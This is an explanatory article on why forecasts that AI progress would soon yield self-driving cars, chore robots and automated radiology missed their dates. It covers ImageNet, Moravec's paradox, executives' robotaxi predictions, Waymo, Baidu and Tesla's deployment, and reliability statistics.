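# Failed predictions that general AI progress would soon bring self-driving cars, household robots and the end of radiologists

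## Why general AI progress was expected to reach the physical world quickly

From about 2012, prominent researchers and company leaders forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon take over much work in the physical world. They predicted that cars would drive themselves anywhere, robots would do the housework, and software would replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other images of the body. None of this happened on schedule, although driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen US cities.

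The forecasts relied heavily on progress in other areas of AI. Between 2012 and 2016, programs quickly became good at recognising objects in photographs and playing the board game Go, and many people inferred that AI would soon be able to drive cars, do housework and read medical scans.

### The results of 2012 to 2016

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs, which online workers sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010, research groups competed each year on a subset of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses at what a test photograph showed, and the result counted as an error if all five were wrong. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015. The 2012 winner, AlexNet, was a deep neural network,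 a program made of many layers of simple units whose settings come from training on labelled examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017, when the winning error rate reached 2.25%.

The "human level" error rate of 5.1% was one person's score, reported by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). That person practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 of the test photographs. That year's winning program got 6.8% wrong on the same pictures, and a second person got 12.0% wrong on a smaller sample. In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, the first published result below 5.1%. They warned that this did not show machines beating people at recognising objects in general. Many of the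 human errors came from not knowing that a category existed, or from confusing similar things, such as the 120 breeds of dog in the collection.

Papers sometimes repeated the number without the warning. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) lists image classification among the tasks where programs had overtaken people, and adds that the programs were about 1,000 times faster.

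In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. The program chose the moves, and a DeepMind employee placed its stones on the board. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, so AlphaGo used neural networks of the same family as the ImageNet winners to judge which positions were promising. DeepMind had trained them on records of human games and then on games the program played against itself. To an observer in 2016, it could look as though one method had solved both vision and something close to intuition.

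### From photographs to jobs

Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese internet company Baidu, offered a rule of thumb in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Harvard Business Review, 2016). If a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, he wrote, AI can probably automate it "either now or in the near future". One of his examples was deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. Fortune repeated the rule in January 2017.

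Judging whether a car is about to hit someone is a small part of driving, and a part where a rare mistake kills. Getting from there to fleets of driverless cars and drivers without work takes several more steps, which forecasters seldom wrote out. In full, the inference has five premises:

1. Perception (working out from camera images and other signals what is there) was the hard part of the task.
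2. Deep learning has solved perception, or nearly so.
3. The same method will extend to the rest of the task.
4. Once a machine can do the task, people will soon put it to use.
5. Its use will replace the people who did the work.

The ImageNet results are relevant to the second premise, and AlphaGo gives some support to the third. Neither is relevant to the last two, which concern customers, regulators, insurers and employers. The conclusion also depends on all five premises, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold should give the conclusion only about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power).

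The third premise draws on the broader observation that AI models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. A *general factor* is a single underlying ability that statistically accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests. A *general-factor forecast* predicts that AI will master a lagging domain soon after its general ability passes some level. Someone who forecasts this way might expect rising scores on exams and image contests to be followed soon by robots that can do housework. A *domain-bottleneck forecast* predicts that a domain's own obstacles, such as scarce data or the need to prove safety, will determine how quickly AI progresses there. If that is right, a much better chatbot may do little to shorten the wait for a household robot.

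Ng's one-second rule is general, but he also called the method's need for data its Achilles' heel. He wrote that a photo tagger needs tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser needs tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio. The internet was full of photographs, but nobody had a comparable stock of recordings of hands folding laundry.

Forecasts that general AI progress will carry over to robotics remain common. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) note in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that technologists have been predicting a turning point for robotics since chatbots took off in late 2022. Newman (2026) reports in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that many people in San Francisco's AI circles believe capable humanoid robots will soon follow AI's progress in office work. Newman responds that robotics is held back by its own technical problems and lists them, starting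 with the difficulty of building and controlling a hand.

### Simon's forecast and Moravec's paradox

Forecasters had made a similar leap half a century before. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the line to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, dates it to 1960 and quotes the surrounding passage, which changes its meaning considerably. Simon distinguished what machines could do from what employers would use them for. Even if machines could do everything, Simon argued, people would keep the jobs where the machines' advantage was smallest, including work that requires flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. The forecast of capability failed, but the guess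 about which jobs people would keep has proved far more accurate.

Some of the early optimism came from chess. According to a 1983 account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted by Muehlhauser, the first AI researchers believed that whoever fully understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human thought. Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*, recalled that the first AI programs played games and proved theorems almost at the first attempt. But when researchers connected computers to cameras and mechanical arms in about 1965, the systems could only sometimes, with luck, find a block on a table and pick it up, even with more powerful machines and larger programs. A later robot, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to cross a large room, computing for some 15 minutes before each metre.

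Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, generalised from this experience in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox, and he explained it by evolution. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both superbly and without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent and people are poor at it, so it looks harder than it is.

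The main objection to Moravec's paradox is that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026). Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find these tasks uninteresting and leave them out. That leaves only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes the paradox seem true. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning may depend on abilities that evolved earlier rather than being a separate skill. Vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning broke through in 2012 and 2013, using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book.

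The objection works against the paradox as a law of nature, but it is weaker against a more careful version in Erdil (2024), *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Erdil argues that age alone cannot make a skill hard to copy, since basic communication is very old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. The skill must also have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction throughout that time, so that natural selection kept improving it. As a rough test, Erdil proposes that the wider the gap between an average person and the best, given equal training, the earlier AI should take over the task. This test places software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons late. Erdil calls this speculative, but it predicts an order that events could prove wrong.

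Moravec's paradox also gave people a reason for optimism. Anyone who had learned from Moravec that perception was the great obstacle had good reason to think it was gone when ImageNet error fell below 5%. But Moravec had also named movement, which ImageNet did not test.

### Four stages between a demonstration and a lost job

In a forecast, "can" may refer to any of four things. *Capability* is the ability to do a task, at least under test conditions. *Reliability* is how rarely a system fails over long use in ordinary conditions. *Deployment* is routine use outside trials and demonstrations. *Replacement* is a fall in the number of people employed to do a job because machines do it instead.

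Moravec's 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* described an industry that had stalled. Small companies had built mobile robots for transport, floor cleaning and security patrols, and had found many eager customers. But customers routinely returned robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner, rolled over an employee's foot or fell down the stairs. Moravec wrote that a robot had to run for six months without trouble to be commercially viable. Changing a robot's route also took scarce and expensive programmers. Only about 10,000 such machines were at work worldwide. A demonstration would have revealed none of these problems, and Newman makes the same complaint about today's robot videos, any of which may show the one success in 100 attempts.

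SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines six levels of driving automation according to how a person and the system divide the work of driving.

| Level | Name | The system | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
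| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, within set limits | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives within set limits, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does the same wherever and whenever a typical driver could | Rides as a passenger |

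The limits on place, speed, weather and other conditions matter as much as the level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, as SAE International points out, because hardly anything unexpected can get in their way. A *robotaxi*, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, is also Level 4. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes such systems as working only in limited service areas. A forecast of cars that drive themselves anywhere is a forecast of Level 5, so robotaxis in selected cities don't fulfil it, however many there are. The level also doesn't measure reliability, because it is based on what the maker designed the system to do, and two Level 4 cars may crash at very different rates.

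Driving and housework are *embodied tasks*, meaning that a machine must sense and act in the physical world to do them. Reading a scan is not, since the images arrive as computer files and the result is a written report. Radiology belongs with the other two because it is a *safety-critical domain*, work in which a single error, such as a missed tumour, can kill or seriously injure someone. It is also tied to patients and hospitals, because somebody must relate the scan to the patient's history, discuss it with the surgeon and answer for mistakes. Radiology is a useful comparison too, because the limits of robot hardware cannot explain why the forecast about it failed. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that deep learning would soon outdo radiologists, his claim was almost entirely about perception.

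### When a forecast counts as missed

Scoring a forecast requires a claim, a date and a threshold. The claim has to name the task and the stage, because "AI will read scans better than doctors" and "hospitals will employ fewer radiologists" can come true decades apart. The threshold specifies the scale required, such as one car or a million, in one city or across the whole country. The forecast is wrong if the threshold has not been met by the date.

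Many well-known remarks cannot be scored as predictions. The AI pioneer John McCarthy reportedly said in 1978 that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away", which cannot be marked wrong before 2478. Ng's "near future" has no date. A scorer also has to check that the forecaster made the remark. Muehlhauser recounts that *Life* magazine in 1970 quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and that Minsky vehemently denied saying so. Elon Musk's forecasts about self-driving Teslas are easier to score because many of them named a year.

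In a 1999 article, Moravec predicted that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Moravec based the date on an estimate of the computer speed they would need. The image-processing part of the human retina, Moravec estimated, makes about 10 million detections of edges and motion a second, and each would take a computer at least 100 instructions, or 1,000 million instructions a second in total. Scaling up by weight to the whole brain gave roughly 100 million million. A simple chore robot would need far less, about 5,000 million, and computers were getting faster every year. Personal computers passed that speed well before 2010. Small robot vacuum cleaners, which Moravec had also predicted, were on sale by then, but person-sized robots that could do almost any simple chore were not.

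## What was forecast for self-driving cars and what arrived

Executives publicly predicted when self-driving cars would arrive, and nearly all of the predicted dates have passed. The table lists the best-known forecasts in the order they were made.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Could count "on one hand" the years until ordinary people experienced self-driving cars | 2017 | Volunteers in Phoenix rode with an employee at the wheel |
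| Elon Musk, Tesla, September 2013 | Cars would do "90 percent of miles driven" within three years | 2016 | Teslas steered themselves on highways while the driver supervised |
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His son, aged 11, would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Late 2019 | A small group in the Phoenix suburbs had driverless rides |
| Wang Jing, Baidu, December 2015 | Self-driving vehicles on the road in three years, mass production in five | 2018 and 2020 | About 100 slow minibuses in 2018; robotaxi trials with safety drivers in 2020 |
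| Elon Musk, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | 2017 | Every Tesla needed a supervising driver |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | A Level 4 ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals, in high volume | 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving fleets would provide "the majority of Lyft rides" within five years | 2021 | Almost none; Lyft had sold its self-driving unit |
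| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch" | End of 2017 | No such drive |
| General Motors (GM), November 2017 | A commercial robotaxi service in dense cities | 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise postponed it |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | None |
| Elon Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxi service for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Two metropolitan areas, with a Tesla employee in the car |

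Brin, a co-founder of Google, spoke at the company's headquarters as California's governor signed a law on testing self-driving cars. Urmson, who ran Google's car project, made his remark in a TED talk. Wang, who headed Baidu's self-driving unit, gave his dates shortly after a Baidu test car completed a 30-kilometre route in Beijing. Fields, Ford's chief executive, made a formal announcement at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, and GM gave its date to investors. Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder and president, published his forecast in an essay, *The Third Transportation Revolution*. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised the million robotaxis at Autonomy Day, a company event for investors.

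The verdict on some of these forecasts depends on their original wording. Urmson said he and his team were "committed to making sure" his son would not need a licence, which is a goal, but people often retell it as a prediction that nobody would need one by 2020. Brin's forecast was loose enough to pass on a generous reading, since Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, began giving rides to members of the public in April 2017. But those cars still had a trained driver at the wheel, and Brin's audience would hardly have considered them self-driving cars for ordinary people.

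### Inferences from AI and business targets

Few of the people who made these forecasts argued from progress in AI. Brin spoke weeks before AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest became public, so he cannot have based his date on the deep-learning boom. He was extrapolating from Google's test cars, which had covered about 300,000 miles with people ready to take over.

Baidu, Ford and GM gave business targets, which show when managers hoped to have a product. The managers had reason to choose early dates because they were competing for engineers and investors, and their rivals were naming dates too. Missing such a target is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement about AI than missing a sincere prediction. Zimmer's forecast was mostly economic. He assumed that the technology would arrive, and predicted that private car ownership would "all but end" in major US cities by 2025 because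 driverless rides would be so cheap that people would give up their own cars.

Musk did base his forecasts on progress in AI. In June 2016 he said that autonomous driving was basically a solved problem, less than two years from completion, and that regulators would need at least another year to examine the data. In April 2022 he said that solving driving meant making neural networks and cameras at least as capable as humans, and that Tesla would do so that year. That argument assumed that perception is the hard part of driving and that deep learning had nearly solved perception.

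Musk also knew why those premises might not be enough. In May 2017 he said the real trick was to get beyond a system that works 99.9% of the time, because nobody should fall asleep in a car that crashes once in a thousand trips. He still expected drivers to be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. In October 2015 he had said full autonomy was about three years away, and that December he said about two. From 2018 on he usually promised it for the current year or the next one. The interval got shorter, whereas a forecaster who was learning from each miss would have lengthened it.

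Tesla investors sued in 2023, alleging that Musk had misled them about the timetable for self-driving cars. A judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that his statements were "puffery", or vague corporate optimism. But many of the statements named a year and a feature, and customers paid because of them. In October 2016 Tesla began selling a "Full Self-Driving" option before the software was available, at a price that later reached $15,000. The version in private cars is still a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise. In January 2025 Musk conceded that cars with an older computer would need it replaced.

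### The 2016 video and the companies that gave up

Tesla launched the option with a video of a Model X driving itself through the streets around Palo Alto, California. A caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In 2022, as part of a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software, testified about how the company made the video. Reuters published the testimony in January 2023. Engineers had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, which customers' cars could not do. Drivers took over during practice runs, and the car hit a fence when the team tried to show it parking with nobody inside. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, not what customers could buy. It was weak evidence even of what Tesla could build, because viewers saw one successful run on a prepared route and none of the failures.

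Ford, Lyft, GM and the ride-hailing company Uber later gave up on building robotaxis. Uber gave its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Lyft sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in April 2021, five months before Zimmer's deadline. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive by then, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off". Ford shifted its effort to driver-assistance systems.

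Cruise got further than any of these. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, but lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Uber and Lyft were wrong about who would build robotaxis as well as when, in the sense that both gave up on building the technology and went on to sell rides in other companies' cars. In Austin and Atlanta, for example, passengers hail Waymo's cars through Uber.

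### Waymo, from 2009 to 15 cities

Google's engineers started work on self-driving cars in January 2009. The project's first ride on public roads with no driver aboard took place on 20 October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin in a small car that had no steering wheel or pedals. In December 2016 the project became Waymo, a separate company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo tested cars in the Phoenix suburbs with nobody in the driver's seat from 2017, and launched a paid service there in December 2018, at first with safety drivers. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides in part of the Phoenix area to anyone with the app.

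Five years passed between the first driverless ride and the first driverless service for the public, which operated in a sunny area with wide, orderly streets. Waymo spent that time working on reliability. Growth after the launch was also slow. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and its Los Angeles service that November.

Waymo's expansion sped up in 2026. In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By the end of October it was in 15, with 15 more listed as next (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the year before, and said in October 2026 that it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

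California, where companies must report their rides to the state, gives the most detailed picture. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than in September 2025. That means roughly seven in ten of Waymo's rides were in California. But rides in the third quarter as a whole fell 3% from the second, while the cars drove 18% more miles. Of those miles, 47.9% were without a passenger, so counting miles makes the service look bigger than counting passengers does. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing new areas.

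The cars have also had to stay off freeways for much of the year. Waymo stopped using freeways in May, resumed at the end of July, and stopped again on 11 November, when California banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company had suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere but kept testing with people behind the wheel. Even before the ban, Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. That count presumably groups neighbouring cities together.

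Waymo has also missed its own targets. In March 2018 it said it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars over two years, starting in 2020, enough for about a million rides on a typical day. In October 2026 it provided about 71,000 rides a day. In February 2026, when it served six metropolitan areas, it raised $16 billion and said the money would help it enter more than 20 additional cities that year. By late October it had added about nine. The business also isn't obviously profitable. Hong reported that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller ventures, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

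### China's operators

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, began charging for rides with no driver in the car in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. By October 2026 it had a presence in 30 cities, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's quarterly results. Its cars drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) autonomously in the third quarter, and more than 390 million kilometres in total by the end of October. By comparison, Waymo's cars drove 50.7 million miles without a safety driver in the second quarter.

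Baidu's figures are broader than Waymo's, so comparing them probably makes Baidu look better than it should. The 30 cities include places where Baidu is only testing, such as London, where it works with Uber and Lyft, and Hong Kong, where it runs driverless tests on the airport island. Its "autonomous" kilometres may also include some with a safety driver. But its driverless business is growing quickly in some places. Orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in one quarter, and Baidu doubled its fleet in Dubai. Two smaller Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also run driverless taxis in several large cities. Waymo's success was therefore not a fluke made possible by a very rich parent, although every operator has started in limited areas and expanded from there.

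### Tesla's robotaxi service

Tesla planned to avoid that city-by-city growth. Waymo maps each area in detail before operating there, and its cars combine cameras and radar with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Tesla relies on eight cameras and a neural network. Musk forecast a million robotaxis in 2020 because, if cameras were enough, a software update could turn every recent Tesla into one.

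Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin on 22 June 2025 for invited passengers, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. A month later, Musk forecast that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the US population by the end of the year, if regulators agreed (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss*, 2025). At the end of 2025, Tesla was serving Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, which hold about 3% of the population. In January 2026, the first few cars in Austin began carrying passengers without an employee aboard.

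Since then the service has grown quickly from a small base. By late November 2026 Tesla ran driverless cars around the clock in eight metropolitan areas: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. The service areas range from 24 square miles in Tampa to 690 in Austin. In the Bay Area a human driver still sits in every car. In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

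Tesla passed Waymo on Texas's register of automated vehicles on 10 November, with 1,302 vehicles to Waymo's 1,297. On 4 December Tesla had 1,958, including 1,224 Cybercabs. Registration only permits a company to use a car without a driver, so the number carrying passengers at any time is lower.

Miles are a better measure, and in October Musk used them to declare victory over Waymo. Tesla's cars had driven 438,000 miles in Austin with no employee aboard in the week ending 18 October, and Musk wrote that it "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that he was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 miles in the city for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months late. Across the country, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in that period, about seven times the 558,000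 Tesla drove in its best week. By October Tesla had driven about 3.3 million driverless miles in total, less than Waymo drove in an average week.

Tesla grew quickly in Austin, by 30% in a single week, and may well have overtaken Waymo there. But the figures don't support Musk's older forecasts. In April 2025 he predicted that millions of Teslas would be operating fully autonomously in the second half of 2026. With less than a month left, the driverless fleet numbers a few thousand at most. He also said owners could add their own cars to the robotaxi fleet in 2026, but in October Tesla moved that to 2027.

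### Whether a taxi with remote staff is driverless

Every robotaxi company employs people who help the cars remotely. At Waymo, a car usually requests help when its software can't confidently interpret something, such as cones that may or may not close a lane. The car sends a question and live camera images to an employee, who can answer the question, mark a lane as closed or, in the hardest cases, sketch a path. The software then checks the suggestion against what the car's sensors detect, and can reject it. The software steers and brakes throughout, so a slow mobile connection delays the trip but doesn't stop the car from braking for a child.

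SAE International's standard distinguishes this *remote assistance*, which gives a car information or advice, from *remote driving*, in which a person steers or brakes from elsewhere. A car that gets advice can still be Level 4. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the company's remote staff give guidance and do not drive. He disclosed that some of them work in the Philippines, which led Senator Ed Markey to raise concerns about security and connection delays.

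People who say the old forecasts have come true can point to how seldom the cars need help. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. That is about 73 an hour, so if each took five minutes, an average of six employees would be busy at a time. Human drivers giving 20 rides a shift would have to work about 2,500 shifts a day to provide 51,000 rides. Waymo needs more than six people on duty because it must cover busy periods and also employs crews who fetch stranded cars, but these people are not doing the work of drivers.

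The sceptics' best evidence is from Cruise. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's staff had been assisting its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, with about 1.5 workers per vehicle. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that the cars received help for only 2% to 4% of their driving time. Even so, a company could evidently run cars with no one in the driver's seat while its software was still far from independent. Waymo's rate of assistance in 2026 was about 40 to 80 times lower, if the two companies counted in roughly the same way, which is uncertain.

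Remote help can also fail when many cars need it at once. When a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an employee a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that employees answered late. Cars stood still at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. The power cut also delayed human drivers, but they did not all depend on the same small group of people. It is also unclear whether the need for help is shrinking. Hubbard found the same rate of requests per mile in the second and third quarters, so the number of requests grew with the distance driven.

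Whether these forecasts came true depends largely on what each one predicted. Brin said that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars, and a passenger alone in the back of a Waymo is doing so, even if remote staff sometimes answer the car's questions. GM and Ford promised this kind of service. Forecasts of Level 5 remain unfulfilled, partly because the cars still rely on remote staff. Paying those staff also counts against forecasts that relied on very low costs, though at Waymo's current rate of requests, the cars and the miles driven without passengers probably cost more than the remote help.

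### How late the forecasts were

The length of each miss depends on whether the forecaster promised that driverless taxis would exist or that they would be common.

| Forecaster | Due | First driverless rides for the public | Delay | Use on the scale forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin | 2017 | Waymo in Phoenix, October 2020 | 3 years | No scale given |
| Wang | 2018 | Baidu in Wuhan and Chongqing, August 2022 | Nearly 4 years | "Mass production" had no threshold |
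| GM | End of 2019 | Cruise in San Francisco, June 2022 | 2.5 years | Abandoned in December 2024 |
| Musk (million robotaxis) | End of 2020 | Tesla in Austin, January 2026 | 5 years | Nearly 6 years overdue, with a few thousand cars |
| Ford | 2021 | None | Abandoned in 2022 | Abandoned in 2022 |
| Zimmer | September 2021 | Not what he forecast | Not applicable | More than 5 years overdue |

The companies that persisted produced a driverless taxi about three to five years later than forecast. The delay was expensive, but the forecasters were right that driverless taxis would arrive, and adding five years to each date would have made their forecasts quite accurate.

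The forecasts of widespread use have failed by a much larger margin. Zimmer forecast that self-driving cars would provide more than half of Lyft's rides by 2021. Lyft provided 828 million rides in 2024, and all of Waymo's rides, about 26 million a year at the October rate, would equal 3% of that total. The share of all driving is even smaller. Americans drive about 63 billion miles a week, according to the Federal Highway Administration's annual totals, and Waymo and Tesla together account for about 4.5 million of them, or one mile in 14,000. Reaching half would take almost 13 doublings, which would happen by about 2039 at one doubling a year, or by about 2048 at the 50% annual growth that Waymo's rides in California showed in September.

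## Rare failures and the time it takes to prove safety

Waymo took five years to get from its first driverless ride to a driverless service for the public, partly because serious driving errors are rare even in a car that is far too dangerous to sell rides in. A company can therefore give a convincing demonstration years before its cars are fit for daily service. Once the cars are good, proving how good they are can take years more.

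### What a flawless drive proves

Suppose a car fails at random and at a constant rate, on average once every M miles. A failure might be a crash, or any error that a safety driver would have to correct. The chance that the car drives m miles without a failure is e^(−m/M).

A car that fails once every 1,000 miles has a 98% chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without failing. A car that fails once every 100 miles still has an 82% chance. Someone who watches one perfect drive therefore learns little about which car it was, and learns even less if the company chose which drive to show, as Tesla did with its 2016 video.

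A car that fails on average once every M miles has even odds of completing a trip of M times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69M miles. The drive from Los Angeles to New York that Musk promised for 2017 is about 2,800 miles long, so a Tesla with even odds of finishing it would fail about once every 4,000 miles. That would have been impressive in 2017, but the average American driver covers about 13,500 miles a year, so an owner who relied on such a car would have faced more than three failures a year.

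A fleet encounters rare failures much sooner than a single car does. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 3.9 million miles a week in the spring of 2026. At one failure per 1,000 miles, they would have failed 3,900 times a week. At one per 500,000 miles, roughly the rate of police-recorded crashes for human drivers in the US, they would have failed about eight times a week. At one per 92 million miles, roughly the rate of deaths from human driving in the US, they would have failed about once in 24 weeks.

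Going from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per 500,000 means doubling the distance between failures about nine times. Getting to one per 92 million from the same starting point takes about 16.5 doublings. The AI evaluator METR estimated that Tesla's driver-assistance software improved at roughly 0.6 doublings a year. At that pace, the two improvements would take about 15 and 27 years.

The rate of real failures varies. The power cut in San Francisco stopped many Waymo cars within minutes of each other, and the rate can change whenever a company enters a new city or alters its software. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that a big software change may bring new problems. A car's past record therefore predicts its future safety less reliably than the formula implies.

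### The long tail and the march of nines

Most driving consists of a few common situations, such as following another car or stopping at a red light. Engineers call the enormous number of rare situations the *long tail*. A flooded road is one example. Waymo suspended its San Antonio service in 2026 after one of its cars ended up on a flooded road, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Each rare situation adds little to the overall failure rate, but together they cause most of the failures that remain once engineers have dealt with the common situations.

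Rare failures are also slow to find. According to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock, Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015. If a situation comes up once in 10 million miles, those cars had only a 12% chance of encountering it in that time. Waymo's 2026 fleet would encounter it about every two and a half weeks.

Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer-vision team for Tesla's Autopilot from 2017 to 2022, described the resulting slow progress to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. Karpathy had ridden around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014, and the drive was perfect. He called the work that followed a "march of nines". Working 90% of the time is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. Karpathy guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines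 in his five years there.

Each added nine of reliability multiplies the distance between failures by ten, which is about 3.3 doublings. Going from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per 92 million takes about five nines, or roughly 8 to 12 years at the pace Karpathy remembered. This estimate is loose because he didn't specify whether the percentages referred to trips, miles or something else.

Whether each nine takes the same amount of work depends on how quickly the remaining problems get rarer. Suppose engineers fix one problem at a time, starting with the most common. If each problem is 10% rarer than the one before it, every 22 fixes cut failures about tenfold, which matches Karpathy's rule. But if the second problem is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on, the failures that remain after k fixes are roughly proportional to 1/k. Each nine then takes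 ten times as many fixes as the last, which makes Karpathy's rule the more hopeful of the two cases.

Both cases assume that each problem needs its own fix. A better understanding of how people behave near roads might solve hundreds of problems at once, which is the best reason to expect that progress in general AI would speed up the development of self-driving cars.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

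Even after a self-driving car becomes reliable enough, its developers still have to prove it. In a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving this proof would require. Their benchmark was the US death rate in 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

The easiest case is a fleet that kills no one during testing. If its true death rate were as high as that of human drivers, the average distance between deaths, M, would be 92 million miles, and the chance of driving m miles without a death would be exp(−m/M). For 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is no higher than that, this chance has to fall to 5%. The fleet must therefore drive M times the natural logarithm of 20, or almost exactly three times M, which is 275 million miles. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

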